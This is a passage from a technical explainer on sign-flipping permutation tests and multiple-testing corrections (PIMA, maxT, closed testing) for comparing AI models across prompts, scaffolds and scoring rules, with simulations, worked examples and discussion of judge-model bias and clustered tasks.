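In their simulations with logistic regression, the standardised test had a false-positive rate close to 5% with as few as 25 observations. They also proved that in large samples the test remains valid however badly the regression model describes the variances, as long as it describes the average outcome correctly. If people with more experience were more likely to receive the AI model and the evaluator left experience out of the regression, the effect of experience would appear as an effect of the AI model.

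Girardi and colleagues explain that shuffling the residuals among people, instead of reversing their signs, works only if all the residuals have the same variance. The variance of a pass/fail outcome is 0.25 for someone with a 50% chance of success but about 0.05 for someone with a 95% chance. Shuffling would give one person's variance to another, whereas reversing a residual's sign leaves its variance unchanged. Many older methods also build artificial outcomes from the shuffled residuals and refit the regression. De Santis and colleagues point out that these outcomes may fall outside the range from 0 to 1, in which case a logistic regression cannot use them. The sign-flipping test avoids this problem because it reverses score contributions without building artificial outcomes or refitting the regression.

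The same test can yield a confidence interval for the size of the effect. In *Robust confidence intervals for generalized linear models*, Panarotto, De Santis and Finos (2026) test possible values of β and keep those the test does not reject. Their search for the ends of the interval assumes that the p-value falls steadily as β moves away from the estimate. They found a simulated data set of 20 observations in which the p-value did not fall steadily, but struggled to find such cases with 25 observations.

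### No difference on any task, or no difference on average

"The models do not differ" can mean that their pass probabilities are equal on every task, which statisticians call the strong or sharp null. It can also mean that the probabilities are equal on average, with the new model better at some tasks and worse at others. This is called the weak null. These terms are unrelated to strong and weak control of the family-wise error rate.

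For a fixed set of tasks, the small-sample guarantee covers only the hypothesis of no difference on any task. Suppose the new model always passes ten tasks that the earlier one always fails, always fails ten that the earlier one always passes, and matches it on the rest. The average difference is zero, and the observed total is always zero. The test never rejects, because it treats stable differences between tasks as noise, so the sign-flipped totals vary like the sum of 20 coin tosses. *Randomization Inference* (2024), a review of such tests, reports that in matched-pair experiments the test is generally conservative for the hypothesis of no average difference. Dividing the statistic by a suitable estimate of its standard deviation removes this conservatism in large samples and keeps the small-sample guarantee for no difference on any task.

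Other work supports using the test for averages. *When Does Inexact Matching Ensure Balance and Inference without Adjustment?* (2026) proves that sign-flipping p-values for a difference in means are valid in large samples under both hypotheses, even if the members of each pair match only approximately. For matched pairs with yes/no outcomes, *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null* (2026) groups pairs with offsetting effects so that each group's total is symmetric around zero, even though a single pair's difference may not be.

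The distinction disappears for pass/fail scores if the tasks are a random sample from a larger population and each model attempts each task once. The difference on each task can then only be 1, 0 or −1, so an average of zero requires 1 and −1 to be equally likely, which is the symmetry the test needs. Differences in graded scores can average zero without being symmetric, since many small gains can balance a few large losses. Evaluators usually write or select their tasks by hand, so they can seldom claim a random sample.

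Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated both kinds of difference, using McNemar's test and success rates taken from a real agent. These are the shares of simulated evaluations in which the test rejected the null hypothesis:

| Number of cases | No difference on any case | 10 points higher on every case | 10 points higher on half, 10 points lower on half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 14.6% | 1.5% |
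| 100 | 1.3% | 44.2% | 2.1% |
| 300 | 2.9% | 94.4% | 5.2% |

The test almost never gave a false alarm in small evaluations, but with 100 cases it missed a 10-point improvement more than half the time. It hardly ever detected effects in opposite directions, regardless of evaluation size.

This limitation matters for dangerous capabilities because a new model can have the same average as before and still be a new threat, for example if it has learned to break into one type of network but become worse at another. An evaluator who expects such a pattern can decide in advance to test each type of task separately, though this adds more tests to the family. When the one-sided test rejects in a small evaluation, the exact conclusion is that the new model is better on at least one of the tasks. Concluding that it is better on average requires the large-sample results or random sampling of tasks.

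### Comparing a model with a fixed pass rate

Sometimes the reference condition is only a number, such as a threshold of 80% or a published average with no results for individual tasks. The evaluator could subtract 0.8 from each of the model's pass/fail scores, so that a pass becomes 0.2 and a fail becomes −0.8. If the model's true pass rate is 80% on every task, these differences have mean zero, and Theorem 1 applies in large samples. However, the differences are not symmetric, because reversing the sign of a fail gives 0.8, which is not a possible difference.

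In a small evaluation, this can produce far too many false positives. Suppose the model passes all ten tasks. Every difference is 0.2, only one of the 1,024 sign combinations reaches the observed total, and the p-value is about 0.001. Yet a model with a true pass rate of exactly 80% would pass all ten tasks 11% of the time, so the test's false-positive rate is more than twice the intended 5%.

With a low threshold, the test instead rejects too rarely. If the threshold is 20%, the sign-flipping test rejects only with at least six passes out of ten, which would happen just 0.6% of the time at a true pass rate of 20%. An exact binomial test, which calculates the probability of the number of passes directly, would reject with five. The differences are symmetric only at a threshold of 50%, because a pass and a fail are then equally far from it.

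The same problem arises in a milder form when the evaluator runs the earlier model 20 times on each task and the new model only once. If both models pass a task 90% of the time, the difference is usually about 0.1 and occasionally about −0.9. The problem also arises if she tests whether the new model is at least ten points better, because subtracting 0.1 from differences of 1, 0 and −1 leaves values that are no longer symmetric around zero. She can keep the small-sample guarantee by running both models the same number of times on every task, saving the individual results, and testing for any improvement at all.

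## Naming the configurations that show the effect

The sign-flipping test gives a valid p-value for one configuration that the evaluator chose in advance. But she has 24 configurations and wants to see all 24 p-values before naming the configurations that show the effect. Girardi and colleagues designed post-selection inference in multiverse analysis (PIMA) for this purpose. PIMA runs the sign-flipping tests for all configurations together and can compare each result with the largest one that chance would produce anywhere in the set.

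*Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the principle with a study that linked eating breakfast cereal before pregnancy to having a boy. The link had a p-value of 0.0034, but the researchers had tested many other foods. When a second team randomly shuffled the babies' sexes, at least one food had a p-value of 0.0034 or less about 28% of the time, so the adjusted p-value is 0.28.

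### One coin for each task

For the program-repair evaluation, with 100 tasks and 24 configurations, PIMA works as follows:

1. Compute each task's contribution in each configuration. For paired scores, this is the difference between the new model and the earlier one. Arrange the contributions in a table with a row for each task and a column for each configuration.
2. Add up each column and divide the total by its standard deviation. This gives 24 observed statistics.
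3. Toss one coin per task. If it lands tails, reverse the signs of the whole row, in all 24 columns. Then recompute the 24 statistics.
4. Repeat step 3, say, 999 times.
5. Combine the 24 statistics from each round into one number, such as their mean or their maximum, and do the same with the observed statistics.
6. The global p-value is the share of the 1,000 combined numbers, including the observed one, that are at least as large as the observed one.

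Dividing by the standard deviation puts the columns on a common scale, so that a configuration with large differences in graded scores doesn't dominate the maximum. Girardi and colleagues combine absolute values, which tests for differences in either direction. An evaluator looking only for improvements can keep the signs.

Tossing one coin per task preserves the dependence between configurations. Suppose a task contributes a in one configuration and b in another. Reversing both signs leaves their product unchanged, because (−a)(−b) = ab. The covariance of two columns depends on these products, so it stays the same in every round of flipping. If the evaluator tossed a separate coin for each configuration, the products would average zero and the flipped statistics would behave as if the configurations were independent.

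Two scoring rules that always agree show the benefit. Their columns are identical and stay identical when the same flips are applied to both. The maximum is therefore the same with one rule or both, so adding the second rule does not make the correction stricter.

*Permutation-based multiple testing when fitting many generalized linear models* (De Santis, Goeman and colleagues, 2024) proves that this works in large samples. If no configuration has an effect, the observed set of statistics and each flipped set become independent draws from the same multivariate normal distribution as the number of tasks grows, so the evaluator does not have to estimate the correlations.

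Small evaluations need a stronger condition than symmetry within each configuration. *Permutation-Based True Discovery Guarantee by Sum Tests* (Vesely, Finos and Goeman, 2021) requires that flipping not change the joint distribution of the statistics for all configurations without an effect.

An evaluator can easily break this condition by reusing one run of the earlier model. Suppose both models pass a hard task 10% of the time, and she runs the new model with two prompts but the earlier model only once. The new model looks better with both prompts if it passes twice and the earlier model fails, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. It looks worse with both prompts with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Reversing the row swaps these two outcomes, which are not equally likely, even though the difference for each prompt is symmetric on its own. If she runs the earlier model separately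 for each prompt, the two outcomes are equally likely.

### Six tasks and three configurations

A small example allows every combination of signs to be counted. The evaluator compares two models on six tasks in configurations A, B and C, and obtains these differences:

| Configuration | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
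| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Her statistic for each configuration is T = Σd/√Σd², where d is the difference on a task. Flipping signs changes the numerator but not the denominator. The observed values are 6/√6 = 2.45 for A, 4/√4 = 2 for B and 1/√5 = 0.45 for C. There are 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs.

The maxT correction compares each observed statistic with the distribution of the largest statistic in the set. In the step-down form, the evaluator starts with the configuration that has the largest statistic. If she rejects its null hypothesis, she removes it and repeats the comparison using only the remaining configurations.

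She starts with A. The original signs are the only combination that takes any of the three statistics to 2.45, because B cannot exceed 2 and C cannot exceed 5/√5 = 2.24. The adjusted p-value for A is therefore 1/64, and she rejects the null hypothesis for A.

She then removes A and compares B's value of 2 with the larger of B and C in each sign combination. B reaches 2 in the four combinations that keep the first four signs. C exceeds 2 when the signs of tasks 2 and 5 reverse and those of tasks 1, 4 and 6 stay. The sign of task 3 doesn't matter, so this happens in two combinations. The two sets don't overlap, because the sign of task 2 stays in the first and reverses in the second. The adjusted p-value for B is 6/64, or 0.094, so she stops and may name only A.

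A common alternative is Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. It is valid under any dependence between the tests. Here are both sets of results:

| Configuration | Uncorrected p-value | Step-down maxT | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/64 (0.016) | 1/64 (0.016) | 3/64 (0.047) |
| B | 1/16 (0.063) | 6/64 (0.094) | 1/8 (0.125) |
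| C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Holm's correction triples the p-value for A because it allows for B and C each having a 1/64 chance of an equally extreme result, although neither can produce one. It doubles the p-value for B because it allows for C having a 1/16 chance of reaching 2, although the true chance is 1/32.

The gap matters more as the list grows. Suppose the evaluator adds configuration D, which scores B's outputs with a second rule that always agrees with the first. Holm's correction now gives A an adjusted p-value of 4/64, or 0.063, so A is no longer significant, while the maxT correction still gives 1/64. With 24 configurations and six tasks, the evaluator could not name any configuration using Holm's correction, because even the smallest possible p-value would become 24/64.

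Removing A after its rejection didn't lower B's p-value, but removing configurations can lower the p-values of later ones. If the evaluator compared C with the largest of all three statistics, 43 of the 64 combinations would match or exceed C's observed value, giving a p-value of 0.67 instead of 0.5.

The maxT correction also needs few random flips. Vesely and colleagues find that about 200 are generally enough for tests at the 5% level, however many hypotheses there are. With 200 flips, a single configuration's p-value cannot be lower than 1/200. Holm's correction for 24 configurations would raise that minimum to 0.12, which is above the 5% level.

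### Why each name is valid

The guarantee comes from closed testing, a general method that Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel published in 1976. For every possible group of configurations, including groups of one, the evaluator uses an ordinary 5% test of the hypothesis that no configuration in the group has an effect. She may name a configuration only if she rejects this hypothesis for every group that contains it.

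*Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (Goeman and Solari, 2011) gives the short proof. The evaluator can name a configuration that has no effect only if she rejects the hypothesis for the group of all such configurations. That hypothesis is true, so she rejects it at most 5% of the time. She doesn't need to know which configurations are in the group, because she tests every group. Her chance of naming any configuration falsely is therefore at most 5%, which is strong control of the family-wise error rate.

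The six-task example has seven groups. These are the p-values when the evaluator combines the statistics by taking either their maximum or their sum, which gives the same p-values as their mean:

| Group with no effect under the null hypothesis | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1/64 | 2/64 |
| A and B | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| A and C | 1/64 | 4/64 |
| B and C | 6/64 | 4/64 |
| A | 1/64 | 1/64 |
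| B | 4/64 | 4/64 |
| C | 32/64 | 32/64 |

At the 5% level, she rejects when the p-value is 3/64 or less. With the maximum, she rejects the null hypothesis for all four groups that contain A, so she may name A. With the sum, she rejects the global null hypothesis but not the null hypothesis for A and C together, because C's weak result dilutes A's strong one. She can therefore claim that at least one configuration shows an effect, but she cannot name A.

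*Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012), a published comment on Goeman and Solari's paper, notes that tests based on the maximum tend to have more power to identify individual effects within closed testing, although statisticians usually regard them as the least powerful way to test a group. An evaluator who wants to name the configurations that show the effect should therefore choose a test based on the maximum before she sees the results.

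With 24 configurations there are 2²⁴ − 1 groups, or almost 17 million, but using the maximum as the test statistic makes it unnecessary to test them all. If B has the largest observed statistic in a group, adding a configuration with a smaller statistic leaves the observed maximum unchanged. It can raise the flipped maxima but never lower them, so the p-value cannot fall. Among the groups in which B has the largest statistic, the hardest to reject is therefore the one containing B and every configuration with a smaller statistic. The same holds for every other configuration, so at most 24 tests are needed, and these are the steps of the maxT correction.

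The maxT correction also avoids the false positives that arise when an evaluator follows a global test with uncorrected ones. Suppose again that the new model is better only in the eight configurations that allow five attempts. The largest statistic among the other 16 exceeds its own 5% threshold at most 5% of the time. As long as all 16 remain in the comparison, the threshold in use is at least as high, because it comes from a maximum over the same 16 and possibly others. The chance of falsely naming any of the 16 is therefore at most 5%. Goeman and Solari (2010), in *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control*, prove that this reasoning holds for step-down procedures in general, provided that rejecting more hypotheses never raises the threshold for those that remain.

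The eight real effects do not affect the calculation for the other 16, because each column's flipped statistics come only from its own contributions. *Permutation in genetic association studies with covariates* (2016) describes a related condition, subset pivotality, which means that the joint distribution of the statistics for the true null hypotheses does not depend on the distribution of the other statistics. Under this condition, an analyst can resample the data as if there were no effects anywhere and still have strong control. According to *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011), the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

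De Santis and colleagues prove that PIMA has strong control in large samples, in both the step-down form and the simpler form that compares every configuration with the same distribution. The proof does not cover small samples, for which the evidence comes from simulations.

Mandl and colleagues claim only weak control for a similar calculation. They applied 48 analysis strategies to data on oxygen levels during brain surgery and later complications, and adjusted the smallest p-value by shuffling. They want to let a researcher report the most convincing of several analyses of one broad question without raising the risk of a false positive.

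### How many configurations show the effect

Closed testing also gives a lower bound on the number of configurations with an effect, in the full set or any subset. The bound for a chosen set is its size minus the size of its largest subset that closed testing does not reject. In the six-task example, the largest such subset is B and C, so at least 3 − 2 = 1 configuration has an effect.

The bound is valid for the same reason that naming configurations is valid. At least 95% of the time, the procedure correctly leaves the group of all ineffective configurations unrejected, and every bound is then correct at once. The evaluator may therefore choose the set after seeing the results.

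When the analyst combines the statistics by taking their maximum, the bound equals the number of configurations she can name. Other ways of combining them can give a higher bound. In an example of Goeman and Solari's with three hypotheses, the tests reject the first hypothesis alone and every group of two or three, but not the second or third alone. The analyst can name only the first effect, but she can claim that at least two of the three effects are real because the largest unrejected group has one member.

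Goeman and Solari also analyse 16 possible side effects of a drug. The smallest p-value is 0.02, and the usual corrections identify no side effects. They test groups with Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values. The results support the claim that at least five of the ten side effects with the smallest p-values are real, and that at least one of three stomach and bowel problems is real, but not which one. Fisher's method assumes independent tests, which Goeman and Solari concede is doubtful here and would be even more doubtful for configurations that share tasks. Vesely and colleagues remove this assumption by using permutations or sign flips to find the thresholds for tests based on sums.

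A capability evaluator could use such a bound to claim that at least one of the eight five-attempt configurations shows an improvement, even if she noticed the pattern only after seeing the results. This would be informative about the threat because it identifies the kind of scaffold involved, but a second team would still not know which prompt to run.

Another approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported results. *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis* (Rognon-Vael and Rossell, 2026) studies one such method, which uses e-values, an alternative to p-values. Controlling the false discovery rate suits someone looking for promising leads, but it doesn't support a claim about a single configuration. Goeman and Solari point out that if a researcher selects only some of the reported results, the false discovery rate among them can exceed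 its intended level. With family-wise control, the evaluator can pick out any of the reported configurations without weakening the guarantee.

### Vaccine hesitancy in 81 models

Girardi and colleagues applied PIMA to a survey of 2,268 people in Italy about their willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. The survey took place before, during and after the spring 2020 lockdown. They counted anyone who gave less than the highest possible willingness score as hesitant, which made the outcome binary, like a pass/fail score.

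They wanted to compare the three periods while adjusting for other differences between the respondents. Four of the variables were numerical: age, perceived risk from the disease, doubts about vaccines, and the deprivation of the person's home city. Each could enter the model as a straight line or as one of two flexible curves, which gave 3⁴ = 81 models. With three comparisons between periods, there were 243 tests. The maxT correction gave these results:

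| Comparison | Global p-value, corrected for three comparisons | Minimum number of models with an effect |
|---|---|---|
| After and before lockdown | 0.0006 | 81 of 81 |
| After and during lockdown | 0.0008 | 29 of 81 |
| During and before lockdown | 0.14 | 0 of 81 |

The first two global p-values are almost the same, but the results for individual models are very different. All 27 models that treat the effect of age as a straight line show a difference between the lockdown and the period after it, compared with only two of the 54 that use a curve. Girardi and colleagues conclude that the difference probably comes from modelling age badly. A flawed model can produce a real association in the data that is unrelated to the period, and no correction for multiple testing removes it.

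An evaluator can look for the same kind of pattern. If the named configurations all use the judge model and none uses the fixed checks, she should suspect that the judge favours the new model's style.

The comparison of the periods before and after lockdown is more convincing because all 81 models show a difference. Girardi and colleagues argue that the difference is real as long as at least one of the models adjusts properly for the other variables, even if nobody knows which one. Similarly, if the new model did better in all 24 configurations, the evaluator could conclude that the improvement is real as long as at least one of them is a sound measure of the capability.

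*Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (Vesely and Andreella, 2026) extends the method to clustered data, such as repeated answers from the same person. It reduces each cluster to a summary and flips the signs of whole clusters. An evaluator can do much the same with families of tasks.

Their example, a study of disability among 5,325 older Italians, shows how much the correction can change the results. They fitted 48 models and tested every predictor in each, 408 tests in all. Before correction, the interaction between sex and age was significant in all 48 models, and the number of chronic illnesses or a related measure was significant in a third of them. In some models, more illness appeared to go with less disability. After correction, neither was significant in any model, while age remained significant in all of them and sex in 71%.

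The correction in that study covers every predictor, including some that a particular reader may not care about. A larger family makes each claim harder to establish, so an evaluator with one question about one capability should not add unrelated comparisons to the family.

### What a named configuration establishes

If the evaluator names the third prompt with the five-attempt scaffold, scored by the fixed checks, she can claim that the new model outperforms the earlier one in that configuration. The procedure guarantees that at most 5% of evaluations that follow it will name even one configuration without an effect. This does not mean that her claim has a 95% chance of being true. In a small evaluation, the effect may still be limited to some of the tasks.

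The claim is only that an improvement exists. The observed improvement in the best of 24 configurations still tends to be larger than the true improvement, even when the adjusted p-value is small.

Naming one configuration but not another does not show that the first works better. In the six-task example, the evaluator can name A but not B. The two configurations gave the same result on four tasks, and A did better on the other two. A sign-flipping test of A against B gives a p-value of 1/4, so the data provide little evidence that they differ. B may also have a real effect that six tasks were too few to detect.

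The guarantee covers only the configurations on the list, which the evaluator has to fix in advance. Even if she names all 24, a fifth prompt or a scaffold that allows ten attempts remains untested, and it might elicit much more of the capability than the named configurations, or none at all.

More tasks would not solve this problem. The coin tosses reverse the results of tasks, so the test measures how much results vary between tasks, not between prompts. To make a claim about prompts in general, the evaluator would need a random sample of prompts from a defined population, rather than the four she wrote herself, and would have to treat the differences between prompts as a second source of chance.

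## Simulations of error rates and power, and the conditions they reveal

The proof that PIMA has strong control applies as the number of tasks grows without limit, but an evaluator may have only 100 tasks. Simulations can show how such a method behaves with a realistic number of tasks. A statistician generates artificial data in which she knows whether an effect exists, runs the test, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs in which the test rejects the null hypothesis is the false-positive rate if there is no effect and the power if there is one.

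Only the simulations behind evalstats, a Python package for analysing AI evaluations, included results from real language models. The simulations of PIMA and related methods used artificial data, so they support conclusions about evaluations only to the extent that evaluation data resemble the artificial data.

### Five analyses of one effect

Girardi and colleagues extended a simulation by Simonsohn and colleagues in which five analyses tested whether a hidden variable affected an outcome. The analyses used imperfect measures of that variable, each with a correlation of 0.85 with it, and all adjusted for a confounding variable. The five analyses resemble five configurations that measure the same capability with different errors.

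Girardi and colleagues generated 5,000 data sets per setting, each with 100, 250 or 500 observations. Across 5,000 data sets, a test whose true false-positive rate is 5% will usually show a rate between 4.4% and 5.6%. The sign-flipping tests stayed near 5% for continuous, pass/fail and count outcomes.

The standard test failed badly in one setting, where the counts had twice the variance that a Poisson regression assumes. It gave false positives 15.4% to 17.0% of the time. Doubling the variance makes the true standard error √2 times the assumed one, so the usual cutoff of 1.96 assumed standard errors is only 1.39 true ones, and chance alone exceeds that 17% of the time. More data would not help, because the ratio of the true standard error to the assumed one would stay the same. (The caption of one figure lists these rates under the bootstrap, but the main text lists them under the standard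 test, which fits the calculation.)

When it used Stouffer's Z, the bootstrap test from specification curve analysis detected more real effects than sign-flipping did with continuous outcomes. With counts, the two methods had similar power.

The simulations also leave out data sets in which only some analyses have an effect, the case that matters most for naming a configuration. In every data set, either all five analyses had an effect or none did. Girardi and colleagues reported error rates only for single analyses and for the global test, and relied on closed testing to support the claim that each named analysis is valid. That argument is sound if the test works for every group of ineffective configurations, but the simulations do not check whether it works with 100 tasks when eight configurations have an effect and 16 do not. The pass/fail outcomes also had a success rate of about 50%,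 whereas a model may succeed on only a few tasks in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

### Bias that every configuration shares

In another simulation, Girardi and colleagues left two confounders out of every analysis. The false-positive rate rose above 30% in all of them, and the global test did no better. The standard test failed in the same way, so the problem came from omitting the confounders rather than from sign-flipping.

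A third, subtler simulation had 200 observations, and most of the analyses replaced at least one confounder with a yes/no variable for being above the median. This discards information, so some of the confounder's influence remains. The one correct analysis had a false-positive rate of 5.1%, compared with 21.1% for the analysis that split all three confounders and 18.0% for the global test based on the maximum. As in the vaccine survey, the correction for multiple testing did not remove the error, because it accounts only for chance.

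When two AI models attempt the same tasks, task difficulty cannot confound the comparison. But anything that raises one model's scores without making it more capable biases the comparison as an omitted confounder would, and adding tasks makes the problem worse.

Suppose two models each solve half of all tasks, but 10% of the evaluator's tasks leaked into the new model's training data, and it always passes those. The new model will score five points higher on average. With 100 tasks, a single sign-flipping test will show a significant improvement about one time in seven. With 1,000 tasks and the same share of leaks, it will do so more than 70% of the time. All 24 configurations use the same tasks, so the leak distorts every one of them, and all 24 may show the improvement. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that the new model is more capable.

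A lenient judge model is less harmful if it is equally lenient to both models being compared. Suppose it passes a quarter of all wrong answers. A true difference of eight points then shrinks to six, which reduces power but does not create false positives. Leniency is more harmful if the evaluator compares the score with a fixed threshold, because a model that solves 20% of the tasks would appear to solve 40%. It is also more harmful if the judge is more lenient to one model. If both models solve half of the tasks and the judge passes a fifth of the new model's wrong answers but none of the earlier model's, the new model appears ten points better.

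*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, the paper that introduces evalstats, demonstrates this kind of error on real data, using 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained human raters had scored every essay, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47), but the average scores from six judge models did (p = 0.00019). Three of the six comparisons between pairs of topics remained significant after Holm's correction. The judges had mainly overrated one topic, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale.

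The judges' agreement with human raters did not reveal the risk of false positives. On a sample of 120 essays, agreement was 0.66 on a version of Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers conventionally call 0.66 "substantial". In the paper's simulations with pass/fail scores, the false-positive rate could be about 37% even when kappa was 0.81. For graded scores, several measures of agreement were most misleading between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that low random error makes a judge agree well with people but also makes a small, consistent bias easier to detect as a significant difference.

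The paper's remedy is prediction-powered inference. People grade a random sample of the outputs, and the analyst uses their grades to estimate the judge's average error in each condition. She then subtracts that error from the judge's scores and widens the margin of uncertainty to account for uncertainty in the estimate. With 30 human-graded essays per topic, the corrected test found no significant difference (p = 0.31). Across 300 random selections of essays for human grading, it rejected the null hypothesis 5.0% of the time.

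The same correction can reveal an effect that a judge misses. In a simulated example with 60 practice job interviews, new instructions improved an AI system's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but made it shorter. The judge favored longer feedback and rated the new version 0.08 points lower. With 15 human-graded items per version, the corrected estimate showed an improvement of 1.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 2.32. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a judge with this bias could miss a real increase in capability.

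Human grading takes a lot of work when there are many configurations, because in a paired comparison people have to grade the same tasks under every condition. If an evaluator ran both models with each of her 12 combinations of prompt and scaffold, 30 tasks would require 720 human grades. The graders also have to be reliable, and she must choose the tasks at random, because grading only the doubtful cases could bias the correction.

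### Related tasks and repeated runs

An evaluator should flip the signs of related tasks together, as *FDE-Bench* does, because flipping them separately can produce too many false positives. Suppose the 100 tasks form 20 families of five similar tasks, and the differences between the models have a correlation of 0.5 within a family. The variance of the total difference is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times what it would be for unrelated tasks. If the evaluator flips each task's sign separately, the flipped totals vary too little, and a 5% test gives a false positive about 17% of the time.

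Andreella, Goeman and colleagues (2024) proved in *Robust Inference for Generalized Linear Mixed Models* that flipping whole clusters (groups of related observations, such as a family of tasks or all the answers from one person) works as the number of clusters grows. They also simulated pass/fail data with 10, 50 or 100 clusters and between 5 and 50 observations in each.

The simulations compared cluster flipping with several standard methods. Ordinary logistic regression, which ignores the clusters, gave too many false positives at every size. So did a simple mixed model, a regression that estimates how much clusters differ. The simple model let clusters differ in their overall success rate but not in the size of the effect. Cluster flipping kept the false-positive rate at 5% in every setting, even with ten clusters, while a mixed model with the correct structure did so in only some. That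 mixed model had more power in large samples, but mostly in settings where its false-positive rate was too high.

In one case that Andreella and colleagues report, flipping whole clusters did not always control the error rate. In that case, a confounder varied within clusters and the effect of the tested variable differed between clusters. Task difficulty is such a confounder if, for example, each novice in a study attempts some tasks with an AI model and some without, and tends to use the model on the harder ones.

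PIMAX, the extension of PIMA by Vesely and Andreella, uses a two-stage version of cluster flipping that adjusts for such variables inside each cluster:

1. Fit a separate regression in each cluster and keep one number from it. If the tested variable changes within the cluster, keep its estimated effect. If it is the same throughout the cluster, keep the cluster's overall level of success after adjusting for the other variables.
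2. Treat these numbers as the data for a second regression, with one observation per cluster. Compute each cluster's score contribution and flip its sign at random, using the same signs for all specifications.

When two AI models are compared on families of tasks, the first stage can simply average the difference between the models within each family. The evaluator then flips the sign of a family's average in all 24 configurations at once. If each novice attempts several tasks, all with or all without an AI model, the novice is the cluster. The first stage measures how well each novice did, and the second compares the two groups of novices.

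Vesely and Andreella simulated both kinds of study with pass/fail outcomes, using 20, 30 or 40 clusters of 10 or 20 observations. Each data set had 100 specifications, all based on closely related measures of one hidden variable. They generated 1,000 data sets per setting and compared PIMAX with mixed models with Holm-adjusted p-values.

The mixed models gave far too many false positives, especially with few clusters. They failed in every setting where the tested variable was constant within clusters, as it is when each novice works either with or without AI. Holm's correction did not prevent this, even though it is strict for 100 closely related tests. It works only if each p-value is valid on its own, and these p-values were too small before correction. PIMAX's false-positive rate never exceeded 5% by more than the simulation's margin of error.

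PIMAX had the most power in every setting when it combined the specifications by their mean. Combining them by their maximum was more conservative but still competitive in many settings. All 100 specifications measured the same real effect, which is the most favourable case for a mean. The simulation therefore supports using the mean for a global claim about interchangeable configurations. An evaluator who wants to name a specific configuration should use the maximum, because a mean dilutes a single strong result.

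The number of clusters limits the evidence, however many tasks each contains. With only four families, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/16, so no result can be significant at the 5% level. The proof for PIMAX also requires many clusters, and the simulations had at least 20, whereas *FDE-Bench* has only 14 task families. For a simple paired comparison, though, the small-sample guarantee of the sign-flipping test can still hold.

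The same rule applies to repeated runs. If the evaluator runs both models five times on each of 100 tasks, the 500 differences are not independent. She should average the differences within each task and flip the sign of that average. More runs reduce the randomness from a model's answers but not the variation between tasks.

Suppose both models pass about half the time, and the true difference between them varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. These are the approximate standard errors of the average difference:

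| Tasks | Runs per model on each task | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 25 | 3.3 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 3.0 |
| 500 | 1 | 3.4 |

Running 500 different tasks once each gives a more precise result than running 100 tasks five times each. If writing a new task is much more expensive than running an existing one, repeating each task a few times can still be worthwhile.

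Neither method handles crossed dependence, where observations are related in two overlapping ways. If 40 novices all attempt the same ten tasks, results from the same novice are related, and so are results from the same task. Flipping each novice's results together accounts only for the first relation. Andreella and colleagues leave this problem to future work, as do Vesely and Andreella.

### Eight prompts and 20 tasks

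The simulations above use at least 50 observations, but developers often compare prompts on fewer tasks. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* examines this situation using Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, which sorted 120 customer-support tickets into categories with eight prompts. One prompt was a bare instruction, and others gave worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. The full set of 120 tickets showed which prompts were really better. The paper then repeatedly drew 20 tickets at random and checked what a developer would have concluded from them.

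A developer who picked the prompt with the highest score would have chosen a suboptimal prompt 43% of the time. Looking for prompts whose one-standard-error bars did not overlap would not have helped much, since she would have found a difference only 0.1% of the time.

Eight prompts make 28 pairs, which are commonly compared using bootstrap confidence intervals. The simplest version, meant to contain the true difference 95% of the time, did so 88% of the time, and a more elaborate version only 82%. Even after a correction for 28 comparisons, at least one interval missed its true difference in about 90% of draws.

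The evalstats package instead uses an interval designed for paired pass/fail data, with the same correction. At least one of its 28 intervals missed the true value in 0.6% of draws, far below the intended 5%. This strictness leaves the analysis with little power. It ruled out the worst prompt in 3% of draws and rarely identified a best one.

With 80 tickets instead of 20, it ruled out the worst prompt 97% of the time, along with about two of the others. It never ruled out the best prompt in 1,500 draws. The 97% figure may be optimistic for new tickets. If each draw sampled 80 tickets without replacement from the pool of 120, any two draws would share about 53 tickets, so the results would vary less than with new tickets.

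An evaluator with 20 tasks and many configurations should therefore expect to single out none of them, even when they really differ. To single one out, she needs more tasks or fewer comparisons. For instance, comparing each of the eight prompts with one reference condition takes eight tests, while comparing every pair of prompts takes 28.

Even a single comparison has limited power at these sizes. The paper also compared pairs of models on random samples from real benchmarks. For pass/fail scores, the exact McNemar test had an average false positive rate of 1.7% and detected 29% of real differences. The less strict mid-p version had a false positive rate of 3.2% and detected 34%. For graded scores, the permutation test had a false positive rate of 4.5%, close to the intended rate, and its power was 72%, compared with 73% for a t-test. Graded scores therefore help with the shortage of tasks,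 provided the grades are unbiased.

### What extra configurations cost

Girardi and colleagues warn against adding "futile" models, which have little chance of detecting the effect and reduce the power of the whole analysis. With the maxT correction, each extra configuration adds another chance of a high score by luck, so the threshold rises for every configuration.

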